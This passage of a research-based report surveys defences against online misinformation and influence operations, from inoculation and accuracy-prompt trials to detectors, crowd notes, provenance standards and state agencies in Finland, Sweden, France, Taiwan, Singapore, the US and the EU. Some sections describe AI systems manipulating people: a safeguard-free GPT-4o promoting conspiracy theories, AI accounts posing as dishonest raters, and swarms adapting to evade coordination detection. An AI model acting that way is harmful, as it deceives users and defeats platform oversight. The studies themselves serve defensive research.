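People scrolling through a feed have to think to look for manipulation without the prompt that a quiz gives them. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, tested one of the videos from the YouTube trial under these conditions. About 3,800 participants scrolled through a realistic imitation of a feed, watched either the inoculation video or an unrelated one partway through, and then continued scrolling.

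The video reduced sharing of emotionally manipulative posts only when the researchers had filled the feed with invented posts designed to test that one technique. The effect disappeared when they added posts with other kinds of manipulation or used real tweets. The real tweets were emotional but not necessarily manipulative, so viewers may have been right not to apply the video's lesson to them. That doesn't explain why the effect also disappeared in the feed with mixed kinds of manipulation. *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic* (McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues, 2023), an earlier British trial with 2,430 people, found that inoculation and "false" tags both reduced engagement with real misinformation in a simulated feed, and that inoculation reduced it more.

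Tests on real platforms have been inconclusive. For *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (2025), Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues spent $15,563 on Twitter (now X) advertisements to show either an inoculation video or a control video to a list of 967,640 accounts. Neither campaign changed what people posted or shared. But X deliberately matched only some of the names the researchers uploaded, and didn't show a video to everyone it matched, so only about 7.5% of the people on the list could have seen one. If the inoculation video had cut sharing from unreliable sites by 10% among its viewers, the average for the whole group would have fallen by 0.75%. The researchers also found that they could get opposite statistically significant results from the same data by choosing different time windows.

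Inoculation wears off, and the format affects how quickly. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people. A text about the scientific consensus on climate change had an effect of 0.74 standard deviations immediately, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29. Videos could also work for a month. *Bad News*, a game in which players run a fake news operation, had an effect of 0.78 at first, but nine days later it was 0.24, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The game's score measured only how unreliable people found misleading posts, so the effect could include greater suspicion of posts in general. How much people remembered predicted how long the protection lasted, and repeating the lesson helped them remember it.

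### Accuracy prompts

An accuracy prompt is a short reminder to consider whether something is true before sharing it. It teaches nothing, and relies on the idea that people often share false stories because they aren't thinking about accuracy. Lin, Garro and colleagues (2024) tested such prompts as advertisements on 33 million Facebook users and about 76,000 Twitter users, in *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*. (Hause Lin also led the chatbot experiments on voters in three countries.)

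Among Facebook users who had shared misinformation in the previous week, the prompt made them 2.6% less likely to do so in the next hour. That means about 26 of every 1,000 who would otherwise have shared some did not. On Twitter, where people received three prompts a day for more than a week, the reduction was between 3.7% and 6.3%. These effects are small, but they come from randomised trials of real behaviour, and there are no such trials of inoculation yet.

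Prompts don't seem to make people better at judging what is true. The meta-analysis critical of inoculation found that prompts changed neither accuracy nor suspicion. This is consistent with the Facebook result, because people can share more carefully without getting better at telling true stories from false ones. A prompt would do little to stop someone from sharing a false story they sincerely believe.

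### Claims written by AI

Most inoculation trials used human-written material. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, used false claims a language model had written about recent events. The team catalogued the persuasion strategies in 214,646 claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. They then taught the most common strategies to some of 749 American adults and reminded them that a persuasive technique doesn't make a claim false.

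Participants rated how believable each claim was on a seven-point scale. The lesson widened the gap between their ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points, which could be due to chance. It widened the gap by 0.42 points on topics they found unfamiliar, but hardly at all on familiar ones. Average belief in true claims was almost identical in every group, so the lesson didn't make people cynical. An accuracy prompt produced no clear improvement on either kind of topic.

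The result on unfamiliar topics is encouraging, because propagandists can exploit subjects that reliable outlets haven't covered. But the lesson included practice with feedback, and people would have to choose to complete it.

### Media-literacy teaching

Media-literacy teaching covers broader habits, such as checking who published a story and what other outlets say. In 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues found that a short list of such tips improved Americans' ability to separate mainstream from false news by 26.5%. In India, the tips helped a highly educated online sample but not people in a rural area.

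Longer courses can work where short lists fail. In a study published in 2025, Priyadarshi Amar, Sumitra Badrinathan and colleagues worked with a government agency in the Indian state of Bihar to teach a four-month course on health misinformation. The study covered about 13,500 students in 583 villages, which were randomly assigned to get the course or not. Students who took it got better at telling true claims from false ones, and were still better four months later. They had also improved on political claims, which the course didn't cover, and so had their parents. The course needed classrooms, teachers and government funding, so it is much more expensive than a video, and it can't easily reach adults.

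Emma Hoes and colleagues (2024) tested media-literacy tips, fact-checks and other common approaches to countering misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Most of the approaches reduced belief in true claims as well as false ones.

### Fact-checks and corrective conversations

In 2020 Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. The fact-checks reduced false beliefs by an average of 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects lasted more than two weeks. Reading the misinformation alone had raised false beliefs by less than 0.07 points. Few trials of inoculation have found effects as large. However, each fact-check deals with only one claim, needs a person to investigate it, and often appears after the claim has spread. People seldom look for fact-checks, and in 2025 Meta stopped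 paying outside organisations to check posts in the United States.

Conspiracy theories are harder to correct. *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, a meta-analysis of 56 samples with 27,996 people, found an average effect of 0.16 standard deviations. Approaches that checked specific claims and tailored the content to a person's own beliefs could have effects above 0.3. Dolan (2026), in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, adds that offering an alternative explanation helps.

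A language model can tailor a correction to each person. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. GPT-4 then argued against that evidence in a three-round conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later, so the effect lasted much better than that of Hackenburg's political conversations. The conversations didn't reduce belief in conspiracies that had really happened, so the model wasn't simply making people doubt everything it discussed. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found none false.

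Running the model costs very little. As with Chen's political chatbots, the main cost is getting people to take part, and a committed believer may be especially unwilling to start a conversation.

The same method can spread conspiracy theories. In a 2026 experiment with 2,724 Americans, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue either for or against a theory that the participant was unsure about. With its safeguards removed, the model was as effective at raising belief as at lowering it. Requiring it to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote the theories, but a hostile operator wouldn't impose that rule.

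Fact-checks by AI can also mislead through ordinary mistakes. Matthew DeVerna and colleagues (2024) showed people a model's verdicts on political headlines. The model correctly identified most of the false ones, but seeing its verdicts did not make participants better overall at judging headlines. They believed true headlines less when the model wrongly labelled them false, and believed false ones more when its verdict was uncertain.

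### Notes written by the crowd

On X, volunteer Community Notes contributors write short corrections and rate one another's notes. X's software models each rating as the sum of the average rating, how generous the rater is, how helpful the note is, and how well the note's slant matches the rater's viewpoint, which it estimates from past ratings. It publishes a note only if the helpfulness part is high enough, because publishing the most popular notes could let one political side outvote the other.

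Suppose 90 raters lean one way and 10 the other. If all 90 approve a note and all 10 reject it, the note has 90% approval, but the software attributes the split to slant and scores it at roughly 50%. If 80% of each group approve a second note, it scores about 80% and ranks higher, despite having less support overall.

Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) compared posts that received a note with similar posts that didn't. Once a note appeared, a post got 46% fewer reposts and 44% fewer likes than it otherwise would have. Over the whole life of the post, the reductions were only 12% and 13%, and views fell by less than 6%, because many people had seen the post before the note appeared. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, found that more than 90% of the notes submitted up to March 2025 never appeared publicly.

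Since 2025, X has also let AI systems write notes, which people still have to rate. This could produce notes faster, but it doesn't help opposing raters agree any sooner. The rating process also remains open to attack. Bao Tran Truong and colleagues (2025) simulated the system and found that dishonest raters making up 5% to 20% of the total could suppress particular helpful notes. Many AI accounts with convincing histories might act as those raters.

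### Labels and proof of origin

Labelling a post as AI-made does little to reduce its influence. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed AI-written policy messages to 1,601 Americans and told some that AI had written them and others that an expert had. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points, and the labels made no detectable difference, although 92% of participants believed them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found the same for conversations.

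Labels may also lower trust in accurate content. When Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) labelled headlines as AI-generated, people believed them slightly less, whether the headlines were true or false. If platforms label only the AI content they detect, users may also assume that unlabelled content is authentic.

Proof-of-origin standards are meant to establish what is genuine. The main one, Content Credentials, comes from the industry coalition C2PA. When someone takes a photo, a compatible camera uses the image to calculate a short code that would change if any pixel did, and signs the code with a secret key. Editing software can add a signed record of each change. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed the file and whether it has changed since.

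A digital signature shows where a file came from, but not that the scene was real, since a genuine camera can photograph a screen. In 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras after a user got the camera to sign an image it hadn't taken. Information about a file's origin also tends to get lost. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers anything about its origin, in the description below the video.

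In an experiment with 595 people, Kevin Feng and colleagues (2023) found that provenance records made users more doubtful of deceptive images, but incomplete records also made them doubt honest ones. Most genuine footage still has no credentials, so their absence proves little. A forged clip like the one from Evin Prison would look like any other video from a witness's phone. The standard is more useful to an army or a news agency, which can require signatures on everything its own staff send.

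A signature is of little use for short posts, because anyone can copy the words without it. Developers can instead hide a watermark in the text by making a model slightly favour certain words, in a pattern that only someone with the key can detect. But rewriting the text weakens the pattern, and operators who run an openly available model on their own computers, as the Chinese teams in OpenAI's report did, can leave the watermark out.

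### Detectors and the base rate

Detectors look for traces that AI leaves in a file, such as unnatural noise in an image or unusually predictable wording. They often do well on the kinds of fakes they were trained on and badly on new ones. Nuria Chandra and colleagues (2025) collected deepfakes that had circulated in 2024 and ran openly available detectors on them. On the usual performance measure, the detectors scored 45% to 50% lower than on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. An attacker with access to a detector can also keep altering a video until it passes.

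Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms, because deceptive fakes are a small share of what people upload. Suppose users post 10 million videos a day, of which 10,000 (0.1%) are deceptive deepfakes, and a detector catches 95% of the fakes but wrongly flags 1% of the other videos. It would flag 9,500 fakes and 99,900 other videos, so only about 9% of its flags would be correct. Reviewing all 109,400 flagged videos for two minutes each would take staff about 3,650 hours a day.

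The platform could set a stricter threshold. If the detector then wrongly flagged only 0.01% of genuine videos but caught 60% of the fakes, it would flag roughly 7,000 videos a day, and about 86% of those flags would be correct. It would miss 4,000 fakes a day. Neither setting is suited to automatically removing every flagged video, though either could help to choose which videos people check first.

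Detectors of AI-written text have improved considerably. In 2023 OpenAI withdrew a detector that caught only 26% of AI text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. Two years later, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested four detectors and found that the best, Pangram, made almost no errors on medium-length and long passages. Influence operations mostly publish short posts, which give a detector less text to analyse. Many honest people also use AI to write or translate, so even a perfect detector of AI text could not tell propaganda from honest writing.

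A platform could ask a language model to judge the claims themselves, but models can also rate true claims too low. Guo and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash their list of persuasion strategies and asked it to rate claims about events after its training. With the list alone, the model gave true claims lower ratings, and the gap between its ratings of true and false claims fell from 0.88 to 0.44 points. When the researchers added the reminder that persuasion isn't proof of falsehood, the gap rose to 1.96 points.

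### Finding coordinated accounts

Platforms can also look for accounts that act together, whatever those accounts say. Software records when each account posts, which links and hashtags it uses and whose posts it shares, then compares the accounts and connects those whose behaviour is too similar to be a coincidence. Investigators examine the resulting clusters. This method avoids arguments about what is true and, unlike AI developers' bans, works whichever model wrote the text.

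Schroeder and colleagues expect a swarm's varied posts to defeat some software of this kind, but swarms may leave other traces. In Orlando's simulation, the campaign agents mostly re-shared one another's posts, which a search for closed circles of accounts could have detected. An operator who knew about the search could tell the agents to share more posts from strangers, but this would take time away from the campaign. Schroeder and colleagues accept that attackers will adapt, and they see detection as a way to make operations more expensive and riskier.

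False alarms can harm real political movements, since protesters and fans also post the same slogan at the same moment, often because someone asked them to. Attackers could also train a swarm to imitate these groups. It is hard to measure how often detection goes wrong because researchers usually test their methods on accounts that platforms have already caught, which can't be used to count the accounts the platforms missed. In a small direct test in 2024, researchers at the University of Notre Dame managed to post from harmless AI-controlled accounts on all eight of the large platforms they tried.

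The Science paper also proposes "AI shields", optional tools that would label posts likely to come from a swarm and let users hide them or move them down the feed. The tools could score posts on the user's own device to protect privacy, and pooled reports from many users could provide an early warning. But a swarm could send false reports to approve its own posts and block its opponents'. There are no trial results for the shields.

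### Protecting perception in headsets

The US military's research agency, DARPA, is working on the narrower problem of attacks on people wearing mixed-reality headsets. These headsets lay digital images over what the wearer sees, for example to mark a route or a suspected enemy position. An attacker who interfered with those images would not need to change anyone's opinions. CSIAC, a Pentagon information centre, lists possible attacks, such as flooding the headset with information to cause motion sickness, placing real objects to clutter the display, and setting off repeated false alarms. DARPA's *Intrinsic Cognitive Security* adds that experiments in virtual settings have already manipulated people's emotions, confused them and reduced their trust in their equipment.

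The programme, also called Intrinsic Cognitive Security, uses formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a system will always behave within stated limits. DARPA (2023) wants such guarantees in place before soldiers rely widely on headsets. For instance, engineers might prove that a headset can never show more than five alerts a minute, however many decoys an enemy sets out. The proof would cover every possible pattern of decoys, including those that nobody thought to try in ordinary testing.

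A proof of this kind depends on how accurately it describes the user. If soldiers become confused at four alerts a minute, a guaranteed maximum of five won't protect them. An enemy might also exploit the limit by filling the queue with decoys to delay a real warning. Researchers therefore need to measure how people react. Virginia Tech (2025) reports that Doug Bowman and Brendan David-John are running experiments on how such attacks affect headset users, so that designers can reduce the effects.

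Keller, in *SRI International to devise cyber security to protect users*, describes a three-year programme to develop the guarantees and then test whether they are useful in real headsets. Military & Aerospace Electronics reports in *Researchers pick three for cyber security protection for mixed reality systems* that three contractors received a total of $20.7 million in mid-2024. The programme is one of the few defences against attacks on perception itself. Its methods would be hard to extend to a whole population, because they rely on engineers being able to specify everything a headset may display, and no one can do that for everything a citizen may see.

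### The defences compared

The effects below use different units, so their sizes aren't directly comparable between rows.

| Defence | Best evidence | Size of effect | How long it lasts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation videos | Randomised surveys in 12 EU countries, 19,735 people | 0.08–0.38 standard deviations | Up to a month in other trials | Little sign that people apply the lesson in a real feed |
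| Inoculation games | Longitudinal experiment with *Bad News* | 0.78 standard deviations at first | Not detectable after nine days | Fades quickly; may add suspicion |
| Accuracy prompts | Randomised advertisements to 33 million Facebook users | 2.6% fewer people sharing misinformation | Measured for one hour | Doesn't improve judgement |
| Media-literacy teaching | Randomised course in Bihar, about 13,500 students | Better at telling true from false | At least four months | Expensive; hard to reach adults |
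| Fact-checks | Experiments in four countries | 0.59 points on a five-point scale | More than two weeks | Slow; one claim at a time |
| AI dialogues | Experiments with 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories | Belief down by about 20% | At least two months | People must agree to talk; also works for false claims |
| Crowd-written notes | Comparison of posts on X with and without notes | 46% fewer reposts once a note appears; 12% over the post's life | While the note is visible | Late, and most notes never appear |
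| AI labels | Survey experiment with 1,601 people | No detectable change in persuasion | Not applicable | Can reduce trust in true content |
| Proof of origin | Experiment with 595 people | More doubt about deceptive images | Until someone removes the record | Platforms drop it; most genuine files lack it |
| AI detectors | Tests on deepfakes from 2024 | Scores 45–50% lower than on older test sets | Until generators change | False alarms at scale |
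| Detection of coordination | Platform removals and simulations | No reliable public error rate | Until operators adapt | Swarms can imitate real movements |
| Headset guarantees | DARPA programme with user experiments | Not yet established | As long as the model of the user holds | Covers only closed systems |

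## State programmes, law and civil liberties

No government has run a randomised trial of its national defences against influence operations. A programme usually starts everywhere at once, in response to a growing threat, so nobody can say how the country would have fared without it. National records can show what a government spent, which operations it found and how quickly it reacted, but they are weak evidence that people became harder to mislead.

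Counts of detected operations are especially easy to misread because they depend on the agency's capacity to detect operations as well as on how many take place. Suppose foreign states run 200 operations a year against a country, and its agency detects 30% of them one year and 60% the next, after hiring more analysts. The official total doubles from 60 to 120, although the number of operations hasn't changed. If the government then closes the agency, the total falls to zero even if the operations continue.

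### Finland and Sweden

In Finland, ministries, companies and voluntary groups share responsibility for keeping the country running in a crisis, under a model called comprehensive security. There is no special agency to counter influence operations. Since 2016 schools have taught "multiliteracy", the ability to interpret and produce text, images and other media, across all subjects. The state uses ordinary criminal law against abuse. In 2018 a Helsinki court sentenced Ilja Janitskin, the founder of a pro-Russian website, to prison, partly for defaming Jessikka Aro, a journalist who had investigated Russian trolls.

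Admirers of the Finnish model often cite the Media Literacy Index, in which the Open Society Institute in Sofia ranked Finland first in Europe in every edition from 2017 to 2023. The institute calculates the index from indicators such as press freedom, school test results and trust in other people, and doesn't test whether people can recognise manipulation.

Catena and colleagues want the EU to draw on the expertise of Finland's Advisory Board for Defence Information, which surveys opinion on defence. In its polls, the share of Finns who wanted armed resistance to an attack even if the outcome looked uncertain rose from 68% in 2020 to 83% in 2022. Russia's invasion of Ukraine probably caused the rise, since schooling can't have changed so many adults' minds in two years.

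Sweden set up its Psychological Defence Agency (MPF) in January 2022. The agency analyses foreign influence, funds research, trains other organisations and helps them respond, but can't order anyone to remove a post. MPF's annual report, *Årsredovisning 2025* (2026), lists a staff of 86 and costs of 172 million kronor, or about €16 million. In 2025, MPF sent the government 37 written reports on operations and reached about 18,000 people through training and outreach. Most of them attended a lecture or seminar, and 435 took part in a course or exercise.

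The agency rated its own results for 2025 as "good", which it defines to include results at least level with the previous year's. Level results also meet its definition of "satisfactory". The grade mostly reflects how much the agency did. MPF's *Budgetunderlag 2026–2028* (2025), a request for funds, cites the government's view that extra money had already produced good results, but the government isn't an independent evaluator either.

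Before the general election of 13 September 2026, the agency exposed a network of about 1,200 fake accounts on X, some partly run by AI. The accounts had produced more than 50,000 posts, comments and reposts since 2025, according to Izvestia Ukraine's summary of Euronews' *How Sweden is fighting AI bots and Russian influence at the polls* (2026). X removed the network.

The day after the vote, MPF and the national cybersecurity centre announced that they had found no foreign cyberattacks or attempts at information influence during the election (B.T., *Svenske myndigheder*, 2026). Yet in late August, *Russiske aktører blander sig i svensk valg med falske historier om statsministeren* (Engelbrecht, 2026) had described several false stories from Russian sources about the prime minister and his deputy, which spread on X and TikTok. MPF's operations chief made a narrower claim than the announcement,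 saying the agency had seen no "extensive coordinated activity" from the actors it follows. Both accounts can be true if the stories were few or poorly coordinated.

MPF had also said before the vote that Sweden and its election were not then a priority for Moscow. A quiet election may therefore owe more to Moscow's lack of interest than to Swedish defences. MPF could test its training more directly by drawing lots to decide which of Sweden's 290 municipalities it trains first, then comparing how trained and untrained staff handle a false report in an exercise.

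### France's Viginum

Viginum, which France created in 2021, investigates foreign digital interference using only publicly accessible material. Its deputy head, Anne-Sophie Dhiver, set out the legal definition of such interference at a parliamentary hearing in May 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 69*, 2026). An operation must involve a foreign actor and manifestly inaccurate or misleading content, spread that content deliberately and on a massive scale by artificial or automated means, and threaten the nation's fundamental interests.

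After Viginum describes an operation, other services, including the intelligence agencies, look for proof of who ordered it. Viginum can report fake accounts to platforms, but the platforms decide whether to remove them. An MP at the hearing said Viginum had 42 full-time posts in 2025, against a target of 65. Its budget is harder to establish because the €318 million that the Sénat reports for its parent body in 2026 also covers the national cybersecurity agency.

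During the municipal elections of March 2026, Viginum found four foreign operations. Storm-1516 copied the campaign website of a candidate for mayor of Paris and misrepresented his programme. Another pro-Russian group, Matriochka, published fake news reports under the names of real media outlets. A third network had more than 100 Facebook pages and 73 websites. The fourth, which Viginum named Rokh Solis, attacked the left-wing party La France Insoumise and several of its candidates.

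Dhiver told Pédech (2026), in *Ingérences numériques étrangères*, that Hebrew characters in website data and the location of some accounts linked Rokh Solis to Israel. Viginum saw similarities with the Israeli company Blackcore but could not identify a client. The case is some evidence that Viginum is even-handed, since it answers to the prime minister's office yet exposed an attack on an opposition party from a country that is not an adversary.

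None of the four operations spread beyond its own accounts and sites, which Dhiver partly credits to public exposure and cooperation with platforms. That is plausible, but most of the operations OpenAI has exposed also failed to find an audience. Exposure hasn't stopped Storm-1516. Viginum's head, Marc-Antoine Brillant, said in a closed hearing that Viginum had attributed 77 operations to it by May 2025 and more than 160 by April 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 68*, 2026).

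Totals for foreign operations are hard to compare. Brillant told MPs that Viginum had detected about 300 in 2024 alone. But *Contre les ingérences, pour un nouveau bouclier démocratique, français et européen !* (2026), by the Haut-Commissariat à la Stratégie et au Plan, counts 259 manipulative "phenomena" since 2021, of which 174 were foreign. The two figures may count different things, such as single actions and whole campaigns.

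Brillant defines the impact of a manipulation campaign as a change in behaviour, and said no serious study had yet produced a reliable way to measure it. His example was the Baku Initiative Group, an Azerbaijani organisation whose fake accounts posted about unrest in the French territory of New Caledonia. The posts had only a few dozen views, but Brillant thinks they probably hardened the positions of some independence leaders. An AI-generated video of a fictitious coup in France got more than 17 million views in December 2025. Its maker, a young man in Burkina Faso, wanted to advertise his video services.

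### Taiwan and Singapore

Taiwan relies on fast official corrections, volunteer fact-checkers and criminal law. Its Anti-Infiltration Act of 2020 sets a prison term of up to five years for people who campaign or make political donations on the instructions of a hostile foreign power. Officials also count ballots by hand in front of anyone who wants to watch. After the January 2024 presidential election, videos spread online that seemed to show officials miscounting votes, and the election commission and fact-checkers quickly rebutted them. Niven's survey found that many supporters of the losing Taiwan People's Party came to distrust the result anyway.

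In 2020 Taiwan's media regulator also refused to renew the licence of CTi News, a channel from the same group as the China Times, citing repeated failures to check facts and interference by the owner. A Taipei court overturned the refusal in 2023, and the regulator appealed. Kao's experiment suggests that the group's newspaper can influence voters, but that alone doesn't justify closing a television channel.

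Singapore gives ministers more direct power. Under a 2019 law known as POFMA, a minister who considers an online statement false and against the public interest can order its author to publish a correction beside it, or order a platform to block it. The author must comply before appealing to the courts. The first recipients of orders included an opposition politician and an opposition party. The courts later upheld most of the orders against the party, so the government can argue that it was correcting errors, but ministers still ruled first on claims about their own performance.

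In July 2024 Singapore's government used a separate law, on foreign interference, to order five platforms to block 95 accounts that it linked to the exiled Chinese businessman Guo Wengui. Many of the accounts had posted videos about Singapore's change of prime minister. Because they were blocked, nobody can observe how far the videos would otherwise have spread.

### Closures in the United States

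The United States has dismantled most of its programmes against foreign influence and election misinformation. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which had about 120 staff and a budget of $61 million, closed in December 2024 after Congress declined to renew it. In February 2025 the attorney general disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and the federal cybersecurity agency suspended its work on election misinformation. In April Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department's remaining office for this work and accused it of censoring Americans. In August the director of national intelligence announced plans to shrink the office that coordinated intelligence on foreign influence.

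These units had some success, such as in September 2024, when the Justice Department, with the FBI's help, seized 32 web addresses that Doppelgänger was using. But their critics also had a legitimate complaint. The Global Engagement Center had funded a British group, the Global Disinformation Index, which also rated American news sites, and the ten it considered riskiest were all conservative or libertarian. Officials said the money was for work abroad. In a related 2024 case about officials who had pressed platforms to remove posts, the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, so it never decided whether the officials had broken the law.

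The offices were still closed in August 2026, according to the former State Department official who spoke to Defense One. The effects of going without a federal defence are hard to measure because the government also closed the offices that would have recorded them. Companies such as OpenAI still publish investigations, but they mainly see what happens on their own services.

| State | Power over online content | Staff or budget | Outside check |
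|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Ordinary criminal law | Spread across government | International index that doesn't test people's judgement |
| Sweden | None; advises and trains | 86 staff; SEK 172 million in 2025 | Press and fact-checkers; the agency grades itself |
| France | Viginum reports accounts but can't remove them | 42 full-time posts in 2025 | Ethics committee and data protection regulator, on methods |
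| Taiwan | Criminal penalties and broadcast licensing | Spread across government | Courts and civil society surveys |
| Singapore | Ministers order corrections and blocks | Spread across ministries | Courts, after the order takes effect |
| United States | None directly; critics alleged informal pressure | About 120 staff and $61 million at the main unit before closure | Courts and Congress |

### European Union law

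The Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections and public debate. A platform that breaks the rules can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The Act regulates how a platform runs its service, for instance whether its design helps networks of fake accounts reach a large audience, but it doesn't make false statements illegal.

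In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act. It found that X's blue tick misled users about who had been verified, that its advertising archive was inadequate, and that it obstructed researchers' access to data. None of these findings concerned what anyone had posted. The Commission had opened a case in December 2024 into whether TikTok had properly managed the risks to Romania's election. Nicolas Roche, who heads Viginum's parent body, told MPs in April 2026 that the Act's rules on reducing risk were good but that the Commission should apply them more forcefully.

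The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The system must also lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it. A chatbot that posed as a pensioner's grandson and talked the pensioner into handing over their savings would seem to meet all these conditions. It is much less clear that the pensioner would suffer significant harm if the chatbot persuaded them to vote for another party.

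The ban also excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so it could restrict a company's chatbot but not a military one. Authorities could impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover from August 2025, but none had announced a fine under this ban by the end of that year.

The European Democracy Shield, which the Commission presented in November 2025, is a set of policies with no new powers to remove content. It includes a European Centre for Democratic Resilience and support for a network of fact-checkers. Dhiver says France has insisted that the centre have no operational role and collect no data on national debates.

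Some French politicians object to the Shield itself. Sylvie Josserand, an MP from the nationalist Rassemblement National, cited a Viginum report estimating that false information accounts for only 0.16% of the time French people spend on media. She asked how anyone could judge whether the EU's measures were proportionate without evidence that disinformation changes votes. Roche replied that foreign interference and false news are different. That is correct, and a small share of media time can still matter in a crisis, but neither point is evidence that disinformation changes votes.

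### Force, intervention and war

The United Nations Charter prohibits the use of force between states but allows self-defence against an "armed attack", which most lawyers take to mean a graver use of force. Lawyers applying these rules to cyberspace settled on physical consequences as the test. Stratagem gives the example of Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. An influence operation rarely causes injury or damage directly. Even if propaganda contributed to a riot, the rioters would first have had to read it, believe it and decide to act.

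The rule against intervention is broader. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice held that an intervention is unlawful if it concerns matters a state may decide freely, such as its political system, and uses coercion. Elections are clearly such a matter, but persuasion is usually not coercion, because voters who read a forged article can still vote as they like. Germany argued in 2021 that disinformation could count as intervention if it deliberately incited riots or civil strife that seriously disrupted an election. The table applies these rules to examples, and lawyers would dispute some of the answers.

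| Act by a foreign state | Use of force? | Unlawful intervention? |
|---|---|---|
| Its broadcaster openly praises a candidate | No | No |
| Its fake accounts spread lies about a candidate | No | Disputed; coercion is hard to show |
| It forges official notices with the wrong polling day | No | Probably, if people lose their chance to vote |
| Its hackers change the vote count | Probably not, without physical damage | Yes |
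| Its malware destroys a power station | Yes | Yes |

A state that suffers an unlawful intervention may take proportionate countermeasures, but not armed ones. Calling the intervention "war" doesn't change this, since its legal category depends on what happened. But if governments came to agree that influence operations could be armed attacks, a state could claim the right to answer a propaganda campaign with missiles. In 1999 NATO bombed Serbia's state broadcaster and killed 16 people. A committee that reviewed the bombing for the UN war crimes tribunal accepted that the broadcaster's communications network could be a legitimate target, but thought propaganda alone would not make the broadcaster one.

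The European Convention on Human Rights allows a government to suspend some rights, including freedom of expression, during a war or another emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The government would have to prove that such an emergency existed, but years of official talk about a war for citizens' minds would make its claim sound more reasonable.

### When the state guards minds

*The fundamental rights risks of countering cognitive warfare with artificial intelligence* (Lahmann, Custers and Scott, 2025) examines proposals to use AI against hostile campaigns. Some systems, such as a monitoring and alert system proposed for NATO, would only watch for suspicious activity. Others would write rebuttals or, as a last resort, take down messages and punish their authors.

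Even a system that only monitors affects people's rights. To tell hostile accounts from ordinary ones, it needs data on both, including those of many people with no link to a foreign power. Its errors could lead to false accusations. Lahmann and colleagues add that officials tend to defer to computers, so they would feel pressure to act on a warning. People who know that the state is watching for falsehoods may also stop making claims they can't prove, including some true ones.

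Lahmann and colleagues argue mainly from European human rights law, under which a state can't ban a statement merely because it is false. The state must show that the restriction is necessary to protect something specific, such as public safety, and that the speech is directly connected to the threat. That is difficult when nobody can establish what effect a campaign had. In Slovakia, for example, an audio deepfake that appeared two days before the 2023 election seemed to capture the opposition leader Michal Šimečka discussing electoral fraud. After he lost, many reports treated the deepfake as decisive, but only 18% of Slovaks had trusted their government before the vote, and Russian influence efforts there went back years.

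A state could appeal instead to the precautionary principle, which allows action against a serious but uncertain risk. Lahmann and colleagues accept this only with strict limits, because it could give officials wide discretion over speech. They suggest letting states use AI against online campaigns only after a competent authority has declared a crisis as defined in the Digital Services Act, which requires extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or health. This limit would suit a forged evacuation order better than a campaign that lasts for years, but it seems right because slow campaigns are the hardest to separate from ordinary politics.

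Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, states may restrict freedom of expression for certain reasons, but they may never restrict freedom of thought, even in an emergency. In 2021 the UN's expert on freedom of religion or belief, Ahmed Shaheed, proposed that freedom of thought protects people from having to reveal their thoughts, from punishment for them and from "impermissible" alteration of them. He also thought states should provide conditions in which people can think freely.

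Advocates of cognitive security can use this right to argue that states must protect citizens from manipulation. But the right also limits how states may protect them. A government that profiled its citizens to find out who had absorbed enemy propaganda would be prying into their thoughts. Courts have rarely applied the right, and there is no agreed test for distinguishing impermissible alteration of thoughts from vigorous persuasion.

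Governments have misused this kind of power. Hungary created a Sovereignty Protection Office in 2023, officially to investigate foreign influence on its politics. In 2024 the office opened investigations into the anti-corruption group Transparency International and the investigative news site Átlátszó, both of which received foreign grants. It could not fine them, but it could demand information and publicly accuse them of serving foreign interests. They could not appeal against its findings. The European Commission took Hungary to the EU's Court of Justice over the law that created the office.

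Armed forces in democracies can also exceed their authority. In 2020 a Canadian military command planned an information campaign aimed at Canadians during the pandemic, partly to prevent civil disobedience, using techniques similar to those from the war in Afghanistan. The chief of the defence staff stopped the campaign, and an internal investigation found that the command had gone ahead without the required approval.

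### Deceptive conduct and the content of speech

Defenders of agencies like Viginum reply that these agencies can stop deception without judging opinions. An agency can ask who runs a website, whether its "journalists" exist and whether 500 accounts share an operator. Dhiver told MPs that it is not for a state service to define what is true or false. The CopyCop network, for example, has created almost 120 French websites since mid-2025. They pose as local news outlets, and most of their content is harmless. An investigator can show that the outlets are fake without disputing what they publish.

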